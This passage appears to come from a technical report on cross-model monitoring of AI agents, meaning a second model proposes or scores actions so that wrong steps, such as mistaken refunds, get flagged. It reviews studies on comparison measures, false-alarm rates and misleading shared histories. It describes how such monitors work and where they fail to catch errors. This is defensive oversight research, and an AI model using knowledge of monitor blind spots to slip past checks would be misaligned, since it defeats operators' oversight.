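They also tested whether an operator could choose a pair without labelled errors. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts and checked whether pairs whose answers differed more shared fewer errors on ten separate tests. Differences in meaning had no detectable association with shared errors after controlling for capability. Differences in text patterns, measured by how well a compression program could shorten two answers together, had a weak but consistent negative association with shared errors, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for capability and meaning. Two models that express different ideas in ordinary conversation may therefore still fail on the same steps.

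The correlation between two models' forecast errors can greatly overstate how much the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, based on their probability forecasts for 568 events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so the models' errors on an event all include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and make unrelated guesses around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about events that happen half the time. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each guess is 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. An operator who records probabilities should convert them into the actions they would lead to, then count how often both models choose the same wrong action.

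## Running both models on one step and comparing their actions

Once the operator has chosen a second model, the software has to run it on the same step as the acting model and decide whether the two proposed actions are equivalent. Running both models is simple, but comparing their actions is harder because two tool calls can differ by one digit and have very different consequences, or share few words and have the same effect.

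### The procedure

For each step that the operator wants to check, the software does six things in order:

1. Freeze the context by saving the instructions, the conversation and the tool results so far, and run no tools until the comparison is over.
2. Give both models the same goal, history and tool descriptions.
3. Collect both proposals before executing either one or showing it to the other model.
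4. Put both proposals in a standard form.
5. Compare them.
6. Record the score, together with both proposals and the saved context.

Freezing the context ensures that both models face the same situation. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents ten times on each task. They point out that once two runs have diverged, their fifth actions respond to different situations, so a mismatch may not reflect a difference in judgement. For this reason, they compared actions only where several runs had reached an equivalent state. Across three models and three simulated environments, agreement measured this way had an average AUROC of 0.81 for predicting whether the agent usually succeeded at a task. The best earlier measure of consistency, which compares the arguments of calls at the same position in each run, had an AUROC of 0.73. In a live comparison, both models start from one saved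 context, so their states don't need to be matched afterwards.

The saved history should contain the acting model's past actions and their results but not its private reasoning, which could sway the second model as much as seeing the proposed action would.

The standard form removes differences that can't change what a call does. The software splits each call into a tool name and a list of arguments, sorts the arguments, fills in default values, and converts amounts and dates to one format, so that "40", "40.00" and "€40" become the same number. It should also break up batch calls, since one model may open three orders with a single call and the other may use three separate calls. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) proposes tool descriptions with machine-readable notes, one of which names the single-item tool that a batch tool replaces.

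### How often a model matches itself

Exact match is the simplest comparison. *LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make agents faster. A small model guesses a large model's next few actions, the large model computes its own actions for those steps in parallel, and the agent keeps the guesses that match. Two tool calls match if they have the same tool name and, after sorting, the same arguments. The comparison replaces every message to the user with the same marker, so any two messages match. Invalid calls never match.

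Treating messages this way works when the large model still decides every action, but it is too coarse for a safety check because it would count "Your refund is on its way" and "What is your order number?" as a match.

Xu and colleagues gave several models the same contexts in which Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, had already acted, and measured how often they matched its actions. The study used four benchmarks. In OpenAGI and TaskBench, models only write plans. The τ²-bench tasks in the study cover telephone customer support, and BFCL has multi-turn tasks with tools.

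| Model proposing the action | OpenAGI | TaskBench | τ²-bench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B again, with reasoning | 97.3% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off | 76.6% | 84.8% | 42.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B as published | 12.8% | 25.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained to imitate Qwen3-32B | 75.0% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 66.7% |

On τ²-bench, Qwen3-32B matched only 65% of its own earlier actions. The earlier run sampled actions with some randomness and the repeat did not, which probably explains part of the gap. An operator using exact match in that setting would get an alarm on about a third of steps even if the second model were a copy of the acting model. Some of these mismatches must be real changes of decision, while others may be trivial, and the match rate doesn't distinguish between them. It is therefore worth running the acting model twice on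 a sample of saved steps before adding a second model, to measure how often the comparison rule raises an alarm when both actions come from the same model.

A high match rate between two models can be misleading. On τ²-bench, the trained imitator matched Qwen3-32B almost as often as Qwen3-32B matched itself. But the imitator had learned from Qwen3-32B's actions, including its mistakes, so its agreement would be weak evidence that an action was right.

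Very small models may also fail to return a valid call. In a separate speed test on TaskBench, the untrained 0.6-billion-parameter model gave no usable proposal in 38% of rounds. The software should record these cases as missing proposals, because a formatting failure is not evidence against the acting model's action.

Whether to compare actions' arguments as well as their names depends on the tools. When Ma and colleagues compared only the names, the average AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.794. The loss was largest in a household game where "go to" made up 41 to 60% of all steps and only the argument gave the destination. In a set of simulated apps, where agents called 173 to 227 different functions, ignoring the arguments worked slightly better, perhaps because strict matching counted differences in unimportant parameters as disagreement. In the shop, comparing names alone is not enough, because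 a refund's amount is an argument.

### Why equivalent actions are hard to recognise

A reader can usually tell from the text whether two answers to a factual question state the same thing. The effect of an action also depends on the software it acts on. Suppose one model requests order 4471 from the shop's database and the other requests the customer's latest order. If the latest order is 4471, both queries return the same record, but a reader can't tell this from the queries alone. After the customer's next purchase, they will return different records. Only the current results matter for a live check, so it can run both queries and compare what they return, provided that both only read data.

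*Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for people who label recorded agent runs, defines sameness more strictly. Two actions are the same if they have the same immediate goal, main output, change to the system's state and defining preconditions. Differences in wording, software interface or kind of identifier don't matter, so both ways of finding order 4471 would count as the same action. But a person has to judge whether actions meet this definition and document that judgement, so an automatic comparison can only approximate it.

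An agent can also complete a task successfully in more than one order. In one of Ma and colleagues' household tasks, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet and succeeded in all ten runs. In five runs it began by looking around, and in the other five it walked straight to a countertop. Two runs picked at random took the same first action only 44% of the time, yet all ten later reached the same point and continued identically. If two models differed like this, flagging the first step would be a false alarm, whichever model was acting.

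The notes in *Small agents should know what their tools do* offer a partial remedy by listing which data each tool reads and which it changes, so software can prove that two calls don't interact. Opening the order and checking the carrier's record only read data, so they can safely run in either order. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, similarly gives credit for all the required actions in a finished run and accepts independent ones in any order.

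A live check, however, compares only one action from each model, so it doesn't show whether the model that opens the order would have checked the carrier's record next. The software could ask each model for its next three actions, but the models would have to choose the later ones by guessing what the earlier calls return. Treating any two read-only calls as compatible takes less computation. A refund and a check of the carrier's record should still count as a disagreement, even though they could be parts of the same plan, because checking the record after issuing the refund doesn't prevent a mistaken refund.

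### Five pairs from the shop

In the pairs below, order 4471 cost 40 euros and is the customer's latest order. A score of 0 means the measure detects no difference, and 1 means a full difference. The entailment scores come from applying a published definition by hand, and a classifier could give different scores. The embedding column lists expected results, not measured ones.

| Acting model | Second model | Should the agent stop? | Exact match | Weighted fields | Two-way entailment | Embedding distance (expected) | Database after sandbox run |
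|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 40 euros on order 4471 | Refund 400 euros on order 4471 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | very small | 1 |
| Refund 40 euros on order 4471 | Check the carrier's record for order 4471 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | medium | 1 |
| Open order 4471 | Open the customer's latest order | No | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | small | 0 |
| Open order 4471 | Check the carrier's record for order 4471 | No | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | medium | 0 |
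| Ask "What is your order number?" | Ask "Could you send me the order number?" | No | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | small | 0 |

Exact match gives all five pairs the same score, although only two of them justify stopping. It is still useful as a quick first test, because two calls that match exactly need no further comparison.

#### Weighting fields by consequence

A field-by-field comparison can give more weight to differences that could do harm. In the table, any difference in tool, order number or amount counts 1 if either proposal is a refund. A difference between two searches or two questions counts 0.1, and a difference in an internal note would count 0. The score is the largest weight among the fields that differ. An average would be a poor choice, because a refund call with an order number, an amount, a currency and a note would score only 0.25 if only the amount differed.

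The operator can take the weights from the effect labels on the tools, which is more reliable than guessing each tool's effect from its name. A low weight can still hide an error, though. If one model opens order 4471 and the other opens order 4417, the difference counts only 0.1, but a later refund may depend on which order the agent opened. Identifiers should therefore have a higher weight than other search terms, even when the call changes nothing.

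Rules for near matches need the same care. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares the runs of different coding agents, treats two search commands as equivalent if they share more than half of their combined distinct words. It also treats two reads of one file as equivalent if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. These rules are reasonable for reading, but if the word rule were applied to deletion, it could equate two commands that delete different folders, because commands that share three words and differ in one each have three of five distinct words in common.

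RC-GRPO's rule for matching a call to a reference allows extra optional arguments. That works in training, where the reference is known to be correct. In a live comparison, neither model's call is known to be correct, and if only one call includes an argument that also sends the customer a replacement parcel, the models disagree about what to do.

#### Entailment, embeddings and a judging model

Free text needs a comparison of meaning. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, use a classifier to check entailment in both directions and define the distance between two actions as

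- 0 if each entails the other;
- 1 if either contradicts the other;
- 0.5 in all other cases.

The entailment check has to run both ways. "We have refunded 40 euros to your card" entails "We have refunded 40 euros", but not the reverse, so the pair scores 0.5. A one-way check could miss the added detail about the card.

Entailment suits messages to the customer better than tool calls. Abichandani and colleagues intend a contradiction to mean that two actions are incompatible, as when two calls to one tool have arguments that lead to different outcomes. Refunds of 40 and 400 euros are contradictory in this sense. But issuing a refund and checking the carrier's record don't strictly contradict each other, because the agent could do both. That pair may score 0.5, the same as two harmless searches. Abichandani and colleagues also warn that their measure depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy.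 They tested it on repeated runs of one model at a time, not on pairs of models.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared answers by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. This gives a graded similarity score even when two texts share few words, but an embedding of a whole tool call can barely change when an important number does. "Refund 40 euros on order 4471" and "Refund 400 euros on order 4471" may have nearly identical embeddings. A threshold loose enough to count two wordings of the same question as agreement could then also count these two refunds as agreement. Embeddings are safer when used only on prose, after the software has compared amounts and identifiers exactly.

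A judging model is more flexible. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) includes instructions for one. The judge receives the user's request, the tool's description and two calls. It checks whether the tools are the same, whether the argument values mean the same thing (as "NYC" and "New York" do), and whether the user would get the same result, and answers yes or no. In that paper, one of the two calls is known to be correct, so the instructions would need changes to work with two unverified calls.

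The judge should recognise that refunds of 40 and 400 euros differ, but it can't identify order 4471 as the customer's latest unless the context includes that fact. A yes-or-no answer also fails to distinguish a harmless difference in searches from a dangerous difference in payments. It would be better to ask the judge what each action would change and whether the difference could harm the customer or the shop. The judge adds another model call and its own errors, so the operator should check its verdicts against a human-labelled sample.

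#### Comparing effects in a sandbox

The most direct way to compare the two proposed actions is to execute each in a separate copy of the system and check what changed. RC-GRPO compares the final state of a simulated environment with the correct one, so different sequences of actions can count as equally good. Xu and colleagues also execute proposed calls in a copy of the environment, though for speed rather than to compare effects.

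In the table, comparing the shop's database after each proposal separates the two dangerous pairs from the three harmless ones. This comparison misses differences outside the database. "You will get your money back" and "You are not owed a refund" contradict each other, but sending either one leaves every record unchanged. The sandbox also needs realistic stand-ins for the bank and the carrier, which the shop can't copy. The comparison has to ignore timestamps and randomly generated reference numbers, or two identical refunds will look different.

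A combination of these measures seems best for an agent like this one. If two calls match exactly in standard form, they agree. If they differ but both only read data, the software records the difference and lets the acting model continue, unless the calls name different customers or orders. If either call changes something, the software compares the important fields or runs both calls in a sandbox. Messages go to an entailment classifier or a judge. This design follows from the known weaknesses of each measure, but the studies above did not test it with two models.

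### Letting the second model only read the action

Instead of asking the second model for a proposal, the software can have it read the acting model's output and measure how improbable that output is. For an output with tokens y₁ to y_T in context x, Gorbett and Jana define cross-model perplexity (CMP) as

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p_B(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

where p_B is the second model's probability and t runs over the T tokens. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.9, CMP is 1/0.9, or 1.11. Lower probabilities raise it.

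Cross-model entropy (CME) uses the same reading but measures how undecided the second model is at each position:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p_B(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p_B(w | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where w runs over every possible token. CME doesn't depend directly on which token the acting model chose at a position. If the second model is almost certain that a refund should be 40 euros and reads 400, CMP rises sharply at that position while CME stays low.

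Averaging over tokens can hide a wrong value in a long tool call. Suppose a refund call has five tokens, and the second model gives the wrong amount a probability of 0.01 and each of the other tokens 0.9. CMP is then 2.73, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. If the call has 40 tokens because it includes a long note about the complaint, the same wrong amount gives a CMP of only 1.24. Scoring the amount and order number separately avoids this problem. Gorbett and Jana found that, on school mathematics problems, scoring only the final number kept most of the signal they got from scoring the whole written solution.

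#### Reading compared with answering

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 2,000 questions from each of four tests. They compared methods on pairs in which the second model was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the first. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the first model's errors.

| Signal | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
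|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model answers too, and software compares the answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| CMP, second model only reads | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| CME, second model only reads | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model judges whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Ten samples from the first model, grouped by meaning | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

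Asking the second model whether an answer is right worked barely better than guessing on three of the four tests. The score was the probability the second model gave to "Yes", so these results don't show how well a model would judge an answer if it reasoned first. They are still a reason to have the second model propose its own action instead of asking it for a quick approval of the first model's.

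On MMLU, having the second model read the first model's answer worked nearly as well as having it produce its own, and better for 5 of the 13 pairs. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so differences in wording or working can't affect the measure. On GSM8K, comparing final answers was better for all 15 pairs. Two correct solutions can differ in many tokens before reaching the same number, and CMP penalises an unfamiliar solution as well as a wrong one. Agent actions can have the same problem, since a correct call may contain a note that the second model would have phrased differently.

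The GSM8K result also owes much to how accurate the second models were. A single comparison gives only "same" or "different". If it flags a share c of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, its AUROC is

(1 + c − f)/2.

In school mathematics, two wrong answers rarely match, so c is close to 1, and f depends mostly on how often the second model is wrong. When the second model was Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99. When it was Llama-3-8B, which solved 61%, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.91. For the correlated pair in the earlier thousand-step example, c is 0.64 and f is 0.10, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. This is a more cautious expectation for similarly accurate models that often make the same mistakes.

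Comparing answers may have been at a disadvantage on TriviaQA because Gorbett and Jana compared the text itself, so two names for the same person would count as different answers. It still did better than reading on both versions of the test. When the models answered from memory, sampling the first model ten times did slightly better still, so a second model isn't always the best source of a warning.

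#### When a stronger second model helps

On MMLU, the AUROC of CMP had almost no correlation with the accuracy gap between the two models (0.12). The highest AUROC, 0.90, came from Qwen-7B reading the answers of the similarly sized OLMo-7B. On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63, and pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small gap. Gorbett and Jana suggest that a second model of similar size may lack the same facts as the first. On GSM8K the correlation was −0.22 and not statistically significant. Each test had only about a dozen pairs, made from the same seven models, so the lack of a correlation is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter.

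With Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, CMP did worse than guessing on TriviaQA with a source text. Its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the entropy of Mistral's own token probabilities. The two models were about equally accurate on the task, at 64% and 65%. In every pair tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the results don't cover a weaker model checking a stronger one. None of the tasks involved an agent.

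For agents, the one real advantage of reading is that a single pass shows how strongly the second model favours the refund, which one sampled proposal can't show. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the chance that the second model, sampled once without reasoning first, would write exactly this call. But many current agents reason before they act, and a single reading skips the second model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this could be a serious drawback. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B matched its own earlier decisions on τ²-bench only 42.5% of the time, compared with 65% when it reasoned. A second model that only reads may thus assign a low probability to an action that it would have chosen after working through the refund rules.

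Having the second model read the first model's action and score its probability takes little compute, but it requires token probabilities and doesn't produce an alternative action. It therefore makes most sense as a first filter when the second model is open. The second model then generates a full proposal of its own whenever the first model's action looks improbable or is irreversible.

### Comparing reasons as well as actions

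Comparing only the models' actions misses cases where they propose the same action for incompatible reasons. For example, both may propose a refund, one because the carrier lists the parcel as lost and the other because it has read the order as cancelled. When the actions differ, the comparison doesn't show why. The models may agree on every fact but interpret an ambiguous refund rule differently.

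Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, tested whether reasons add information beyond a count of votes. Five agents answered 2,750 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. All five were instances of Qwen3.5-27B, with instructions that asked for different styles, such as systematic checking or looking for counterexamples. Whenever they disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and rated six things:

- how far the two sides relied on the same evidence;
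- how much new information the minority introduced;
- how strong the minority's argument was;
- how certain the majority's language was;
- how complex the reasoning was;
- whether the two sides diverged early, midway or only at the conclusion.

A simple statistical model then combined the ratings with the vote count to predict whether the majority was right. The average AUROC rose from 0.770 with votes alone to 0.802. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, from 0.798 to 0.867. On ARC-Challenge's science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.766, but the agents got 96% of those right, so there were few errors to learn from.

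Calibration improved too, with the average ECE falling from 0.084 to 0.036. Part of that improvement probably comes from fitting the statistical model to known answers, which would also have helped the plain vote count. The ranking results were more robust. When Jiang trained the statistical model on three sets of questions and tested it on the fourth, the average AUROC was still 0.802.

The gain came from having a model read the reasoning. Embeddings of the same reasoning, combined with the vote count, reached only 0.773. This fits the concern that embeddings miss the details that determine whether an argument works.

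Jiang tested different models only by replacing two of the five agents with Llama-3.1-8B, on two question sets. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC of votes alone from 0.798 to 0.881, and adding the ratings raised it to 0.904. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, votes alone had an AUROC of 0.675, and adding the ratings raised it to 0.687. The ratings therefore added 0.01 to 0.02 with the mixed team, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tests when every agent used Qwen. The ratings may add less when the votes come from different models, but one mixed team is too little evidence to be sure.

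There is hardly any evidence about the reasons behind matching answers. Those reasons would matter most when both models propose the same mistaken refund. Jiang reports an AUROC of 0.59 for detecting errors among unanimous answers on StrategyQA. But the method gives every unanimous question the same default ratings, and the paper doesn't make clear where the remaining signal comes from.

With two models there is no majority, so an operator would have to adapt the ratings. For the parcel agent, the most useful ratings are probably whether both models relied on the same facts and where their reasoning diverged. If both cite the carrier's record but count the days differently, someone should clarify the refund rule. If only one model used the record, the agent should reread it before sending any money. The software should treat the written reasons only as clues about what to check next, because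 a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

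## Disagreement over the course of a long task

On the software tasks in Mehta's tests, agents averaged between 10 and 82 steps, depending on the model. When two models are compared at every step of such a task rather than once, false alarms accumulate, and both models come to depend on a history that the acting model produced.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and alarms at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in T good steps is

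1 − 0.95^T.

If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% over 10 steps and 92% over 50, with an average of 2.5 false alarms over 50 steps. An agent that stopped at every alarm would interrupt nearly all its 50-step tasks, including those where nothing was wrong. The operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step to reduce the chance of any false alarm over 50 steps to 10%. The equally accurate second model in the earlier example stopped 80 of 800 good actions, or 10%. At that rate, 99.5% of 50-step tasks would have at least one false alarm.

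Real alarms are unlikely to be independent. If two models interpret an ambiguous refund rule differently, they may disagree every time the rule matters. Suppose each alarm lasts for a block of five steps. The average is still 2.5 alarms per task, but only 40% of tasks have any, because each task now has ten independent blocks instead of 50 independent steps. If the software recognises a repeated disagreement, it can ask about the refund rule once and apply the answer to the later steps.

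Comparing fewer steps also helps. If only 3 of the 50 steps change anything, checking just those reduces the chance of a false alarm to 14%. But this skips the lookups that a later refund depends on, so the software should also check any step that selects a customer or an order.

### A history that misleads both models

In a live comparison, the second model reads the acting model's past actions and their results. Suppose the customer's order is 4471, but the agent opened order 4417, which the carrier lists as lost. Every later result is about the wrong parcel. Both models may now propose a refund, but their agreement shows only that a refund fits the record they were given. Comparing the models when the agent chose the order number would have been more likely to reveal the mistake.

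Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes the same problem for one agent's confidence. A confidently wrong action produces a misleading result, which can make the agent appear more certain at the next step. Mao argues this but doesn't measure it, and proposes lowering the confidence carried forward when a tool's result differs from what the agent expected. That wouldn't help here, because the agent expected an order record and received one. It would help if order 4417 didn't exist and the tool returned an error.

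An unnoticed mistake could make agreement much less reliable. In the thousand-step example, the correlated pair's agreements were right 91% of the time. If 10% of steps now follow an unnoticed mistake, and both models always propose the same wrong action on those steps, agreements are right 80% of the time, and disagreement catches 41% of the acting model's errors instead of 64%.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives a reason to keep the acting model's private reasoning out of the shared history. The experiment used pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, and gave the agent reasoning written for the other version. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when the history showed it was locked, and in 45 when the history showed it was unlocked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 41 of 104 pairs in both cases. The agents'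 actions followed the reasoning far more than the recorded lock. These are small models, and the experiment didn't involve a second model checking the first, but it suggests that a second model could copy a mistake from the reasoning even when the history contradicts it.

If the reasoning is removed, the second model still sees the misleading tool results. Before a refund, it could instead start from the customer's original message and repeat the lookups the decision depends on. It might then open order 4471 and find that the parcel arrived. Repeating steps this way takes several extra calls and is safe only for actions that change nothing. As Lin and colleagues point out, repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment instead of measuring the same event again.

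### Good steps and failed tasks

A confidence signal can be calibrated at every step and still give the wrong probability for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one flip of a fair coin. In the shop, the flip could represent whether a customer means order A or order B.

Suppose an agent opens order A and then refunds it, when there is a 50% chance that the customer meant order A. A confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The whole task also has a 50% chance of success, because both steps are right if the customer meant A and wrong otherwise. Multiplying the two scores would wrongly give 25%.

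Suppose a confused agent opens order A but refunds order B. Each step is still right half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each step is still calibrated. But the two steps are never right together, so the task always fails.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. It is 1 for the agent that refunds the order it opened and −1 for the confused one. Step-level calibration doesn't determine ρ. An operator who knew exactly how often each disagreement signals a wrong action would therefore still be unable to calculate the task's chance of success by multiplication.

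The counterexample depends on what counts as a right step. If a step is right only when the task can still succeed afterwards, opening order A is wrong for the confused agent, and a confidence of 0.5 is no longer calibrated. This definition removes the counterexample in theory, but nobody can observe whether a step meets it while the agent is working. Multiplying the confidences also assumes that the agent can't repair a failed step, although many agents retry.

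Lin and colleagues found that step errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household game, were concentrated in some attempts more than independence would predict. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 games, and each attempt was limited to 50 steps. A built-in planner calculated a route to the goal after every step, and a step counted as right if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. If errors were independent, multiplying the steps' success rates would give the chance that all of them were right, which was 49% for the first 20 steps. The actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%.

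An attempt could also fail without a wrong step. A step that left the plan the same length counted as right, so an agent could wander until it ran out of steps. The published totals imply that about 68 of Qwen's 249 failed attempts had no wrong step, as did about 46 of 284 for a second agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B. If two models both kept proposing the same plausible but useless searches, comparing their proposals would not reveal the problem.

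In attempts where Qwen made a wrong step, the first one came about 35% of the way through, and the agent's average stated confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these attempts, the remaining plan later became as short as it had been before the error, yet only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error. Harder games may explain part of it, since they probably cause both more errors and more failures. Even so, an alarm raised when the agent makes the wrong step would be more useful than one raised after it has used its remaining steps on recovery.

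### Confidence compared with the step number

Lin and colleagues also tested whether an agent's stated confidence predicts success better than the step number alone. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and its estimated chance of completing the task. The baseline calculated a probability using only the number of steps taken so far.

Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 multi-document questions from HotpotQA, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played ALFWorld with a 50-step limit. For the three open models, the table shows the AUROC for predicting the task's outcome, calculated over all steps.

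| Model and task | Average steps | Tasks solved | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 3.2 | 66% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 51% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 38.3 | 32% | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated chance of success did slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's stated chance ranked successful runs above failed ones better than the step number, which had an AUROC of only 0.495, but its probabilities were much worse calibrated than the baseline's. In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better than the stated chance for both models. The long runs came only from small open models, so they don't show how a frontier model's confidence would behave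 over 50 steps.

The step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful attempts end early and failing ones continue to the limit. An agent still searching at step 40 is probably in trouble. The agents' estimates didn't reflect this. Over the last ten steps, the stated chance of success was 42 percentage points too high for Qwen and 83 too high for Llama. Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means its confidence tended to be higher in attempts that failed.

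Tests of cross-model disagreement also need this baseline. A count of disagreements tends to rise as a task gets longer, so it could predict failure in ALFWorld without containing any useful information about the agent's choices. The baseline must use only the steps taken so far, because the final length of a run often reveals whether it failed but isn't available while the agent is still working.

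### One model compared with itself

Mehta measured disagreement over whole agent runs, but compared repeated runs of the same model rather than runs of different models. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents could search for document titles, retrieve a document or give a final answer.

A model's answers were right 82 to 87% of the time when its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41 to 65% of the time when they followed four or more. Much of this gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude, which had few inconsistent runs to compare.

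The AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 for detecting failures comes from the consistency measure that worked best for each model, so it may be slightly too high. In a separate comparison on 100 questions with three of the models, variation between runs had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence, requested after each run. Li and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence at the end was the better signal on most of their harder research tasks.

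Mehta reports that divergence is concentrated at the second step. This result comes mainly from Llama, whose runs had diverged by then on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5 and 19% across all four models. Agreement at the second step barely predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. The more successful measures used final answers or complete action sequences, which are available too late to stop an individual action.

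Many of the early differences must have been harmless. Two Llama runs matched only 38% of the time at the first step, yet Llama answered 74% of questions correctly. Two different models would probably differ at least as often as two runs of one model in how they begin a search. The match rates must use a stricter definition than the divergence figures, since two Claude runs matched only 74% of the time at the second step, while Claude's runs were reported to diverge on only 4 to 6% of questions.

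The share of mistakes that were consistent varied by model. Claude's runs followed at most two sequences of actions on 61% of the questions it got wrong by majority vote, compared with 25% for Llama. Requiring three runs to agree raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, while the other three models gained 6 to 14 points. A second model is meant to catch consistent errors, but on the hardest questions, about 30% of them were right answers that the automatic scoring rejected because of their wording.

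### The missing direct test

A direct test would give two independently trained models the same steps from an agent's task, compare the actions they propose, and check whether the acting model was wrong more often when they disagreed. A limited search of preprints found no such test, but the search did not cover robotics research, where one may exist. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

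| Study | Different models? | Same agent step? | What it compared agreement with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Yes | No, mostly standalone questions | Whether the answer was right |
| Gorbett and Jana | Yes | No, standalone questions | Whether the answer was right |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, including a small imitator of the large model | Yes | Nothing, since they measured match rates for speed |
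| *Don't Overthink It* (2026) | No | Yes | Whether the task succeeded |
| Ma and colleagues | No | Yes, after matching equivalent states | Whether the agent usually succeeded |
| Mehta | No | Only until the runs diverge | Whether the final answer was right |

*Don't Overthink It* comes closest to the live setting. Its method, TrACE, samples several actions from one model at each step and takes more samples if they disagree. In a simulated house, steps with at least 75% agreement came from successful tasks significantly more often than steps with less than 50% agreement. This doesn't show that the agreed actions were right, because an easy task can produce both high agreement and success.

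The claim that models disagree more about wrong actions than right ones comes from question answering, as does the evidence that a second model can catch confident errors. Standalone questions don't contain the results of an agent's earlier mistakes, so the published AUROCs may be too high for late steps in a long task. They could also be too low for steps where the agent can settle the question by checking a database.

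A signal can also detect wrong steps without improving the task's outcome. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studied uncertainty signals that trigger steering, a change in what an agent does. Signals with a higher AUROC for failure did not produce larger improvements, and the signals' ranking of steps within a run barely matched the ranking by how much steering helped. The four steering methods agreed moderately on which runs could recover, but barely on which step to change. Cross-model disagreement may have the same weakness.

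A method from Liu and colleagues could supply the missing evidence. At each decision, they copy the environment, execute each available type of action in its own copy, and let the same agent continue from there. A researcher could do this with the two models' proposals whenever they differ. If both branches complete the task, the disagreement was harmless, but if only the branch with the second model's action succeeds, stopping was justified. The researcher would need to run each branch several times, because an agent's later choices can vary by chance.

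### Turning step scores into a view of the task

The software can use each step's score to decide whether to allow that action. Judging the whole task, for example to decide whether to review its result, requires a rule for combining the scores. The invented cases below use the earlier weights of 0.1 for a harmless difference between searches and 1 for a difference involving a refund, plus a new weight of 0.6 for different order numbers. Unless a case says otherwise, the agent records each disagreement but continues with its own action.

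| Case | Sum | Average | Maximum | First score of at least 0.5 | Task succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, with 15 harmless differences between searches | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.1 | None | Yes |
| 10 steps, with different refund amounts at step 9 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 | Step 9 | No |
| 10 steps, with a refund questioned at step 3 and then confirmed by the carrier's record | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 | Step 3 | Yes |
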